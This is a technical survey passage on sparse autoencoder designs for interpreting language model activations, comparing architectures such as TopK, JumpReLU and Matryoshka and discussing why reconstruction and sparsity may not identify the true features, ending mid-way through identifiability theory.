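# Choosing between sparse autoencoder designs: identifiability, stability and other criteria beyond reconstruction and sparsity

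## What a sparse autoencoder does and how designs differ

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to decompose the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers at every layer, called an activation. An SAE rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to describe what each direction represents. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs.

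Since 2023, researchers have proposed many SAE designs and mostly ranked them by how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activation and how few directions it uses to do so. They disagree about whether these measurements identify the right design. A dictionary can do well on both and still consist of directions the model does not use, and two training runs of the same design can produce different dictionaries.

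### Why activations need taking apart

The simplest way to interpret an activation is to take one neuron at a time, collect the inputs that activate it strongly, and look for what they have in common. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

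The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents each of its $M$ concepts as a fixed direction in a space of $n$ dimensions, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and their overlap causes little interference if only a few concepts are active on any one input. A single neuron then responds partly to every concept whose direction has a component along its axis, which is why the inputs that activate it look unrelated. Researchers call the directions the model uses its true features, and nobody can observe them in a language model. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, add that a faithful and interpretable sparse decomposition would be useful even if the hypothesis were false.

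### Encoding, sparsifying, decoding

Let $x$ be an activation and let the SAE have $M$ latents, its internal units. The encoder turns $x$ into a list of latent values, and the decoder turns the list back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent owns one row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The column is the latent's atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The vectors $b$ are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most latent values to zero, and the sparse vector $f(x)$ that results is the code. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss of the form

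$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where $S$ penalises codes with too much in them and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For a sense of scale, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 atoms on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, and aimed for 16, 32 or 64 active latents.

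In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the SAE has four latents, with unit-length atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_4 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Each latent's encoder row equals its atom, and the offsets are zero. Multiplying the activation $x = (1.3, 1.6)$ by the encoder rows gives the pre-activations, the values before $\sigma$ is applied, which are 1.3, 1.6, 2.06 and −0.08.

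If $\sigma$ only set negative values to zero, three latents would stay active and the decoder would output $1.3\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2 + 2.06\,d_3 = (2.54, 3.25)$, about twice the vector it should rebuild. The atoms overlap, so the sum counts the same content more than once. If $\sigma$ instead keeps only the largest value, the code is $(0, 0, 2.06, 0)$ and the decoder outputs $2.06\,d_3 = (1.24, 1.65)$, with a squared error of 0.0064.

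### What each design changes

Most designs alter $\sigma$, the penalty, or both.

| Design | Year | Latents that stay active | Training loss beyond plain squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 2023 | all with a positive pre-activation | L1 penalty on latent values |
| Gated | 2024 | those with a positive gate | L1 penalty on the gate, plus a second reconstruction term |
| TopK | 2024 | the $k$ largest on each input | a term that revives unused latents |
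| JumpReLU | 2024 | those above a learned threshold | penalty on the number of active latents |
| BatchTopK | 2024 | the $n \times k$ largest across $n$ inputs | a term that revives unused latents |
| Matryoshka | 2025 | BatchTopK rule in the original version | reconstruction errors from nested parts of the dictionary |
| AbsTopK | 2025 | the $k$ largest in absolute value | no sparsity penalty |

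The SAEs that Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues applied to language models in 2023 used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The goal was to keep the number of active latents small, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. They instead used an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent magnitudes, which does have one. However, training can lower this penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking all the latent values and lengthening the atoms to compensate. Designers prevent this by holding every atom at length one, or by weighting each latent's penalty by the length of its atom.

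The more serious problem with L1 is shrinkage, which means that it pushes activations below their correct values. If a single latent's correct value is 1, its loss at activation $f$ is $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at $f = 1/2$, even though $f = 1$ would reconstruct the input perfectly. The latent is active either way, so shrinkage makes the reconstruction less accurate without making the code sparser.

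*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) puts the older designs into one framework, in which each maps a pre-activation $u$ to the non-negative value $v$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(v - u)^2$ plus a sparsity penalty.

- With an L1 penalty $\lambda v$, the answer is $\max(u - \lambda, 0)$: every surviving value loses $\lambda$. This is soft thresholding.
- With a fixed charge $\lambda$ for being active at all, keeping $u$ costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $u^2/2$. So $u$ survives, unchanged, whenever it exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. This is hard thresholding, and it is the JumpReLU rule.
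- With no charge but a cap of $k$ active latents, the $k$ largest values survive unchanged, which is TopK.

The Gated SAE, introduced in April 2024, kept the L1 penalty but applied it only to the gate, the part of the encoder that determines which latents are active. Another part estimates their magnitudes. Because an on-off switch passes no gradient, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-authors applied the penalty to the gate's positive pre-activations and also trained those values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The extra pass increased the compute for each training step by half. In their measurements, the reconstructions of L1-trained SAEs were systematically too small, more so as $\lambda$ grew, while those of Gated SAEs showed almost no bias.

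To test whether removing shrinkage explained the whole benefit, they froze the encoder and decoder directions of an ordinary L1 SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran a related test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They fixed the decoder and the set of active latents, then re-optimised the non-zero values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, and the correction again closed only part of the gap between the two. A penalty therefore seems to affect which directions an SAE learns as well as how large their coefficients are. The effect on directions is more serious for anyone who wants to interpret the dictionary.

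TopK comes from the same paper by Gao and colleagues. It lets the user set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. Large dictionaries can also have many dead latents, which stop activating at some point in training. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes TopK as the most popular current choice.

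JumpReLU followed in July 2024, when *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave each latent its own learned threshold and penalised the number of active latents directly. In the toy dictionary, the input $(1.3, 0)$ needs only atom $d_1$, but latent 3 still gets a pre-activation of 0.78 from the overlap. A ReLU latent can remove this false activation only with an offset of −0.78 or lower, which also reduces the correct 2.06 on the earlier input to 1.28 or less. A threshold of 1 removes the 0.78 and leaves the 2.06 unchanged. A tiny change in the threshold almost never changes the loss on a single input, so ordinary gradients can't train it. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, and the training method estimates its slope from inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

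TopK uses the same number of latents, $k$, for every input, regardless of how much the activation contains. BatchTopK instead keeps the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so the average is $k$ but individual inputs can differ. Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. An input's code should not depend on the other inputs in its batch, so after training they switched to a fixed threshold, equal to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

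All of these rules forbid negative latent values. If the toy SAE is given $(-1.3, -1.6)$, the opposite of the first input, the pre-activations are −1.3, −1.6, −2.06 and 0.08. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps 0.08 and reconstructs almost nothing, while AbsTopK keeps −2.06, the largest in magnitude, and reconstructs the input as well as before. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts come in opposite pairs, such as male and female, and that a non-negative SAE has to use two atoms for each pair. They report that AbsTopK reconstructs better than TopK or JumpReLU across four language models, and they show one latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

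Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, leave $\sigma$ alone and change what the dictionary has to do. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the latents have an order, and several nested prefixes (say the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000) must each rebuild the activation without help from the rest. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) writes the loss as

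$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \big\lVert x - \big(W^{\text{dec}}_{1:m} f(x)_{1:m} + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $m$ runs over the prefix sizes and the last term deals with dead latents. A small prefix has few atoms to cover all inputs, which favours general directions early in the order and leaves specialised ones for later. The aim is to limit feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one general latent into several narrow ones.

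### The reconstruction-against-sparsity plot

Sparsity is usually reported as L0, the number of active latents averaged over inputs. For reconstruction a common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. Many papers also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the language model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

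A single SAE gives one point on a plot of error against L0, which is rarely enough to compare designs, because a design can nearly always reduce its error by using more active latents. So experimenters fix the dictionary size, train the same design several times with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$, and plot the results as a curve, with error falling as L0 rises. Suppose that at an L0 of 32 design A has an FVU of 0.20 and design B has 0.25, and that B needs an L0 of 50 to reach 0.20. A is then better in that part of the plot, and if its curve lies below B's everywhere, A is better by this measure at every L0. The Gated paper's main result comes from comparing L0 at similar error, where the gated design needed half as many active latents.

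Designs have to be compared at the same dictionary size because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach. The result can also depend on the error measure. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but it harmed next-token prediction less only at the sparsest setting, $k = 16$. More fundamentally, the plot can mislead because neither axis measures how well the learned features match the true ones.

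### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The order of latents in an ordinary SAE is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their encoder rows and atoms leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Latent 12 in one SAE therefore has no particular relation to latent 12 in another, so comparing what two SAEs have learned has to begin with pairing up their latents.

The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two atoms, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Computing it for every pair gives a table with one SAE's atoms as rows and the other's as columns. One-to-one matching uses each row and each column once, in the pairing with the largest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible one.

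| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| $a_2$ | 0.90 | 0.30 |

In this example, both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are closest to $b_1$, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total of 1.25. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70, so the algorithm chooses this pairing for its higher total.

Two figures summarize such tables. PW-MCC is the mean absolute similarity over the one-to-one pairs, here 0.85. The sharing rate is the fraction of latents whose match reaches a similarity cutoff, usually 0.7, and is 100% here. The absolute value is essential for AbsTopK because flipping the signs of both an atom and its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

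One-to-one matching takes a lot of computation for large dictionaries, so some researchers match each atom to its nearest neighbour, even if another atom is already matched to it. In the example, this would raise the mean similarity to 0.925 and hide that $b_2$ went unused. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses the nearest-neighbour rule with the 0.7 cutoff and checks it against Hungarian matching. The two methods matched nearly the same set of latents, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The shortcut therefore seems safe for counting matches in SAEs like those in the paper. Comparing the codes also requires reordering one SAE's latents to follow the pairing, flipping signs where the design allows it, and then checking whether the two SAEs give the same input the same values.

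## The case for and against judging by reconstruction and sparsity

Matching one dictionary against another requires a second training run or a set of known features. Reconstruction error and L0 require only the activations, so they work in any network, even when nobody has a list of concepts to look for. For example, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) plots reconstruction error against L0 for a weather-forecasting network and suggests using the curve to compare SAE architectures.

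Reconstruction and sparsity are also quick to measure. Squared error is already part of the training loss, and it is as easy to compute for 16 million latents as for 50. Human ratings of latents, by contrast, are slow and expensive to collect. Scores on task-based benchmarks such as SAEBench vary so much between runs that small improvements to a design are hard to detect, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *SynthSAEBench* (2026).

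Completeness is another argument for low reconstruction error. If the reconstruction leaves out part of an activation, no description of the latents can explain what the model does with that part. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports a test of how much the missing part matters in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes with a comparable error did. The missing part therefore matters more than its size suggests, which strengthens the case for low error but also means that squared error can understate the damage.

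The argument that low reconstruction error suggests correct directions depends on sparsity. Almost any large set of directions can rebuild an activation if enough latents are active, but wrong directions should cause large errors when only 20 are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, identify this as the implicit premise of SAE evaluation.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

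Taken literally, the standard criterion has an absurd optimum. An SAE with one atom for every activation in the dataset would have an L0 of 1 and no error, and it would explain nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid this by counting the bits needed to send the activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each token. On a large dataset the one-off cost of the decoder becomes negligible, and the cost per token is at most about

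$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $D$ is the number of latents, $B$ is the number of bits for an active latent's value, and $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits that identify the latent. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so a larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it reduces L0 enough to pay for itself.

Ayonrinde and his co-authors apply the formula to a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, the SAE takes about 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. They give 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, which has one atom for every possible 128-token sequence. They appear to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket, and adding them gives about 2,006. The SAE takes the fewest bits either way, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

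This method fixes an error tolerance and trains SAEs of different sizes that meet it. It then rounds their latent values as coarsely as the tolerance allows and picks the SAE whose codes take the fewest bits. The paper applies the method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned latents that resembled whole digits, and the narrowest and densest learned small fragments. The selected SAE learned pen strokes that several digits share. The result is appealing, but it comes from one small dataset, and the judgement that strokes are the right features was made by eye.

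Description length and L0 can also rank SAEs differently when features split. Suppose two features occur together on half of all inputs and each occurs alone on a quarter. An SAE with one latent per feature has an L0 of 1.5. A second SAE has one latent for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the combination. It reconstructs the inputs just as well with an L0 of 1, so it scores better on sparsity.

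If the features are either on or off, encoding each latent takes as many bits as the entropy of its on-off pattern. This is 0.81 bits for a latent that is active on a quarter or three quarters of inputs, and 1 bit for one that is active on half. The two-latent SAE takes 1.62 bits per input and the three-latent SAE takes 2.62, so one latent per feature gives the shorter description length. When two features are strongly correlated, the ranking reverses, because their combination is common enough that giving it its own latent shortens the description.

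### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

The same two features show how reconstruction can go wrong when the dictionary size is fixed. Let their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the possible inputs be $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$. The SAE has two latents, only one of which may be active at a time ($k = 1$), and the offsets are zero. The true dictionary contains $f_1$ and $f_2$. The mixed dictionary contains $f_1$ and the normalised sum $s = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

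| Input | Probability | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The true dictionary leaves out one feature whenever both are present. The mixed dictionary reconstructs that common case exactly and has error only when $f_2$ appears alone, where its closest reconstruction is $(f_1 + f_2)/2$. Its error is a quarter of the true dictionary's at the same L0 and dictionary size. Tilting $s$ until it is about 38° from $f_2$ reduces the error further, to 0.110, the lowest any two atoms can reach here.

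With $k = 2$ and non-negative codes, the true dictionary reconstructs every input exactly, while the mixed dictionary still has an error of 0.125 because reconstructing $f_2 = \sqrt{2}\,s - f_1$ would require a negative code value. The dictionaries' curves of error against L0 therefore cross. If the design allows negative values, as AbsTopK does, both dictionaries reach zero error, but the mixed one uses fewer active latents (1.25 on average, against 1.5).

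In this example, the true dictionary has the shorter description length. It needs 1.62 bits, compared with 2.31 for the mixed one, because the mixed dictionary's second latent takes two different non-zero values.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a general version of the $k = 1$ result. Suppose that an input contains $m_i f_i + m_j f_j$, and that latent $i$ is active but the limit $k$ excludes latent $j$. The missing feature causes a squared error of $m_j^2$. Tilting atom $i$ toward $f_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the error to

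$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2},$$

which at first falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On inputs where feature $j$ is absent or has its own active latent, the tilt increases the error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error. Whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, and training moves away from it.

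The proof assumes perpendicular features and an SAE without offsets. The second assumption seems to matter. The theorem requires only that features sometimes occur together, but when the same researchers trained SAEs with offsets on uncorrelated features, they saw no mixing. The offset may absorb the average of the inputs, leaving only correlations for the SAE to use.

### Experiments with known features

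Those SAEs came from a toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, an SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then initialised an SAE to the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the correlated feature, or a negative component when the correlation was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could gain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter because the two subjects rarely occur together.

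Their larger model has 50 perpendicular features in a 100-dimensional space, with random correlations. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, with an average of 11 features active per input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at several values of L0. They also built a correct SAE by hand, using the true features as its encoder rows and atoms.

At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE matched the hand-built one. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent in the trained SAE was wrong, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the hand-built SAE limited to the same L0. The trained SAEs had lower error whenever L0 was below 11, so in that range a researcher using the standard plot of reconstruction error against sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary.

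The effect also appears when L0 is only slightly too low. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about a similar model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, reports an error of 0.42 for an SAE trained at $k = 4$ and 0.53 for the correct SAE cut to four active latents.

Damage from a low L0 can also be hard to undo. In the 50-feature model, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end of training. When searching for the right L0 during training, it would therefore be better to start too high and lower it.

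### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the mean absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms in one SAE. If many latents mix in the same frequent feature, their atoms share a component and overlap more. When the true features are perpendicular, two atoms that contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature have a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, while correct atoms would have zero. In the 50-feature model, the mean similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The measure needs no labels, but it requires training SAEs at several L0 values.

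They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the overlap between atoms rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. The same region gave the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled concept. This agreement between a label-free measure and a labelled test is the best evidence that the toy model's result applies to language models.

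The overlap measure is less precise on Gemma than in the toy model, where its minimum marked the true L0. On layer 5 of Gemma, the overlap stays nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, and its minimum lies somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore estimate L0 from the bend before the sharp rise. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. A procedure that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on real models.

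For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate a correct L0 of 200 to 250 and point out that most openly available SAEs have values below 100. If the estimate is right, many of the SAEs in use mix correlated features. The comparison is rough because the best L0 also depends on dictionary size. When they used an SAE with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model, the best L0 was near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents mixed in some of the features that had no latent of their own.

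### Is the choice of L0 to blame?

A defender of the standard criterion can accept all these results and blame them on a badly chosen L0. In the 50-feature model, reconstruction and correctness agree once L0 is 11. Designers could first find the right L0 and then compare reconstruction at that value. Some training methods may help them find it. In the same toy model, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 across a wide range of penalty weights. The post on the 20-feature model suggests another solution. Its SAE recovered every feature when trained on the sum of a loss with too low an L0 and a heavily weighted loss with too high an L0.

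The reply is right about those experiments, but it is inconsistent with the claim that reconstruction and sparsity are enough. Error nearly always falls as L0 rises, so designers can't find the right L0 from the plot and have to use another measure, such as atom overlap or probing. Description length doesn't solve this problem, because it is used to compare SAEs with nearly equal error, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SAEs of the same size trained at different L0 values don't have equal error.

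There may also be no single best L0. In a Gemma SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a comparison with known features in which the atoms were most accurate at one L0 and the latents fired most accurately at another.

A stronger test of reconstruction sets L0 to the correct value and checks whether the SAE learns the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional synthetic activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 active on average, and gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a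 cosine similarity above 0.8.

They then varied the frequencies so that a few features were common and most were rare, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. Reconstruction didn't distinguish TopK from the other designs, even with the right L0 and number of latents. The features were also independent, so the SAEs could not have been exploiting correlations.

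A defender could fairly object that 71% is a mediocre score and that a correct dictionary might do better, since the reconstructions from the three failed designs left plenty of room for improvement. That objection doesn't apply to *SynthSAEBench*, where the design with the best reconstruction was among the worst at finding features. The benchmark has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features and a true L0 of 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five random seeds for each.

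Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but recovered the true features best, though their recovery dropped at low L0, apparently because of dead latents. In a further test at an L0 of 25, packing the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, led the Matching Pursuit SAEs to explain more of the variance but match the true features less well. Their more flexible encoder was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to lower the reconstruction error.

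These SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there were features, and a dictionary that is too small also encourages mixing. The defender could therefore add that the size was wrong too. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the mismatch deliberately, because they expect any SAE on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. Even when both L0 and size are correct, feature absorption can still occur, in which a general latent stays off where a more specific one has taken over its role.

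On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues measured how much of the reconstruction score depends on learning the directions. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. The ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance. An SAE whose atoms stayed fixed at their random starting directions explained 58%, and one whose atoms had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting directions explained 79%. The 79% result is weaker evidence against using reconstruction as a criterion than it looks, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of an atom's squared length free to change. Learning directions does improve reconstruction, but the SAE with fixed random directions still reached more than two thirds of the ordinary SAE's score. A very low score is therefore a good reason to reject a dictionary, but a high one is weak evidence that its atoms are the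 model's own features.

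## The view that a design should provably recover the true features

A wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations well, so some researchers look for a guarantee that rules out wrong dictionaries. On this view, the best design is one for which minimising the loss provably yields the true features, under conditions that the data plausibly meet. Such a proof is appealing because nobody can compare a dictionary with the true features of a language model, and the proof applies to every dataset that meets its assumptions, even if the true features are unknown.

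The property these theorems aim at is structural identifiability, which means that the data and the training objective together determine the true features, up to order and scale. Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the true features, and let every activation be $x = Af$ for some sparse code $f$. The features are structurally identifiable if every dictionary $A'$ that minimises the loss has the form

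$$A' = A\,P\,S,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $S$ multiplies each by a non-zero number. The definition has to allow for order and scale because no data could settle them. The order of latents is arbitrary, as noted earlier, and doubling an atom while halving its latent's values leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Any other difference counts as a failure, even a slight tilt of one atom toward another.

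Activations won't meet a theorem's conditions exactly, but supporters of this view can still argue that there is little reason to trust a design on messier data if it fails on ideal data. That is a sensible use of the theory, but it requires theorems that are correct and apply to SAEs as people train them.

### When a sparse code is unique

Most of the theory comes from sparse dictionary learning, a field older than SAEs. Like SAE training, dictionary learning fits a dictionary and sparse codes that reproduce the data, but it doesn't restrict how the codes are computed. Without the sparsity requirement, infinitely many dictionaries would fit equally well, because any invertible matrix $M$ turns one solution into another, since $Af = (AM)(M^{-1}f)$.

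Even with a fixed dictionary, one vector can have several codes. Suppose the dictionary contains the atoms $e_1 = (1, 0)$, $e_2 = (0, 1)$ and $s = (e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The vector $e_1 + e_2$ has an exact code with two active latents, each with value 1, and another with a single active latent, $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The second code has the lower L0 (1 against 2) and the lower L1 penalty (1.41 against 2), so minimising either one selects the composite atom. The vector is the same whether $s$ is a feature of the model in its own right or the model has only the features $e_1$ and $e_2$ and they happen to occur together, but the composite atom is the right answer only in the first case.

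The spark of a dictionary shows when this ambiguity can arise. It is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, is zero. In the example, any two atoms are independent, but $e_1 + e_2 - \sqrt{2}\,s = 0$, so the spark is 3. Codes with at most $k$ active latents are unique exactly when

$$\text{spark}(A) > 2k.$$

If two different codes with at most $k$ active latents each give the same vector, subtracting them gives a linear dependence among at most $2k$ atoms. Conversely, if at most $2k$ atoms are linearly dependent, splitting the terms of that dependence across the two sides of the equation, with at most $k$ on each side, gives two codes for one vector. With a spark of 3, codes are therefore guaranteed to be unique only if they have at most one active latent.

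In $n$ dimensions the spark is at most $n + 1$, and randomly drawn directions reach that maximum with probability 1. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, a spark of 769 would make codes unique up to $k = 384$, far more than SAEs normally use. Structured directions can have a much smaller spark. Word vectors, for example, are known for relations such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. If four of a model's features satisfied this relation exactly, king + woman and man + queen would be the same vector with two different codes, and the spark would be at most 4. With even one such relation in the dictionary, the condition fails for every $k \ge 2$.

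Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible in general, so people use conditions that imply it. The simplest is mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two unit-length atoms:

$$\mu(A) = \max_{i \neq j} |a_i \cdot a_j|.$$

If $\mu(2k - 1) < 1$, then the spark exceeds $2k$. In any set of $2k$ atoms, each atom's total overlap with the others is then less than 1, its inner product with itself, so the others cannot cancel it. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition for uniqueness, $\mu(k - 1) < 1$. This is too loose, because the three-atom example meets it for $k = 2$, with $\mu$ at 0.71, but $e_1 + e_2$ has two codes.

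Coherence is easy to compute, but its guarantee is weak. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence a dictionary of a given size can have. For 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.036, which guarantees unique codes only up to $k = 14$. Bussmann and colleagues used 16 to 64 active latents with dictionaries of up to that size. A learned dictionary will also have much higher coherence than the bound, because a single pair of similar atoms is enough to push $\mu$ close to 1.

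The restricted isometry property, or RIP, asks that the dictionary roughly preserve the lengths of sparse codes. For uniqueness at sparsity $k$, the relevant form is

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert f \rVert^2 \le \lVert Af \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert f \rVert^2$$

for every $f$ with at most $2k$ non-zero values and some $\delta < 1$. The difference between two $k$-sparse codes is such an $f$, so the left-hand inequality gives

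$$\lVert f - f' \rVert^2 \le \frac{\lVert Af - Af' \rVert^2}{1 - \delta}.$$

Codes that reconstruct to nearly the same activation must therefore be nearly the same. The spark condition doesn't ensure this, because it counts two atoms as distinct if they are linearly independent, even if they are only a thousandth of a degree apart and the slightest noise makes them impossible to tell apart. RIP is more useful because real reconstructions are never exact, and guarantees about agreement between training runs rely on an approximate version of it. But RIP is hard to verify, because it has to hold for every combination of $2k$ atoms.

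### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

Spark, coherence and RIP all take the dictionary as given, while an SAE has to learn it. The main uniqueness result for learning is a 2015 theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, which *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts. In this version, for a given $k$ and dictionary size, there is a finite set of $k$-sparse codes for which the following holds. Suppose $A$ turns these codes into activations, and another dictionary $A'$ of the same size reproduces the activations exactly with its own $k$-sparse codes. If both dictionaries have a spark above $2k$, then $A'$ equals $A$ up to order and scale, and the codes agree in the same sense.

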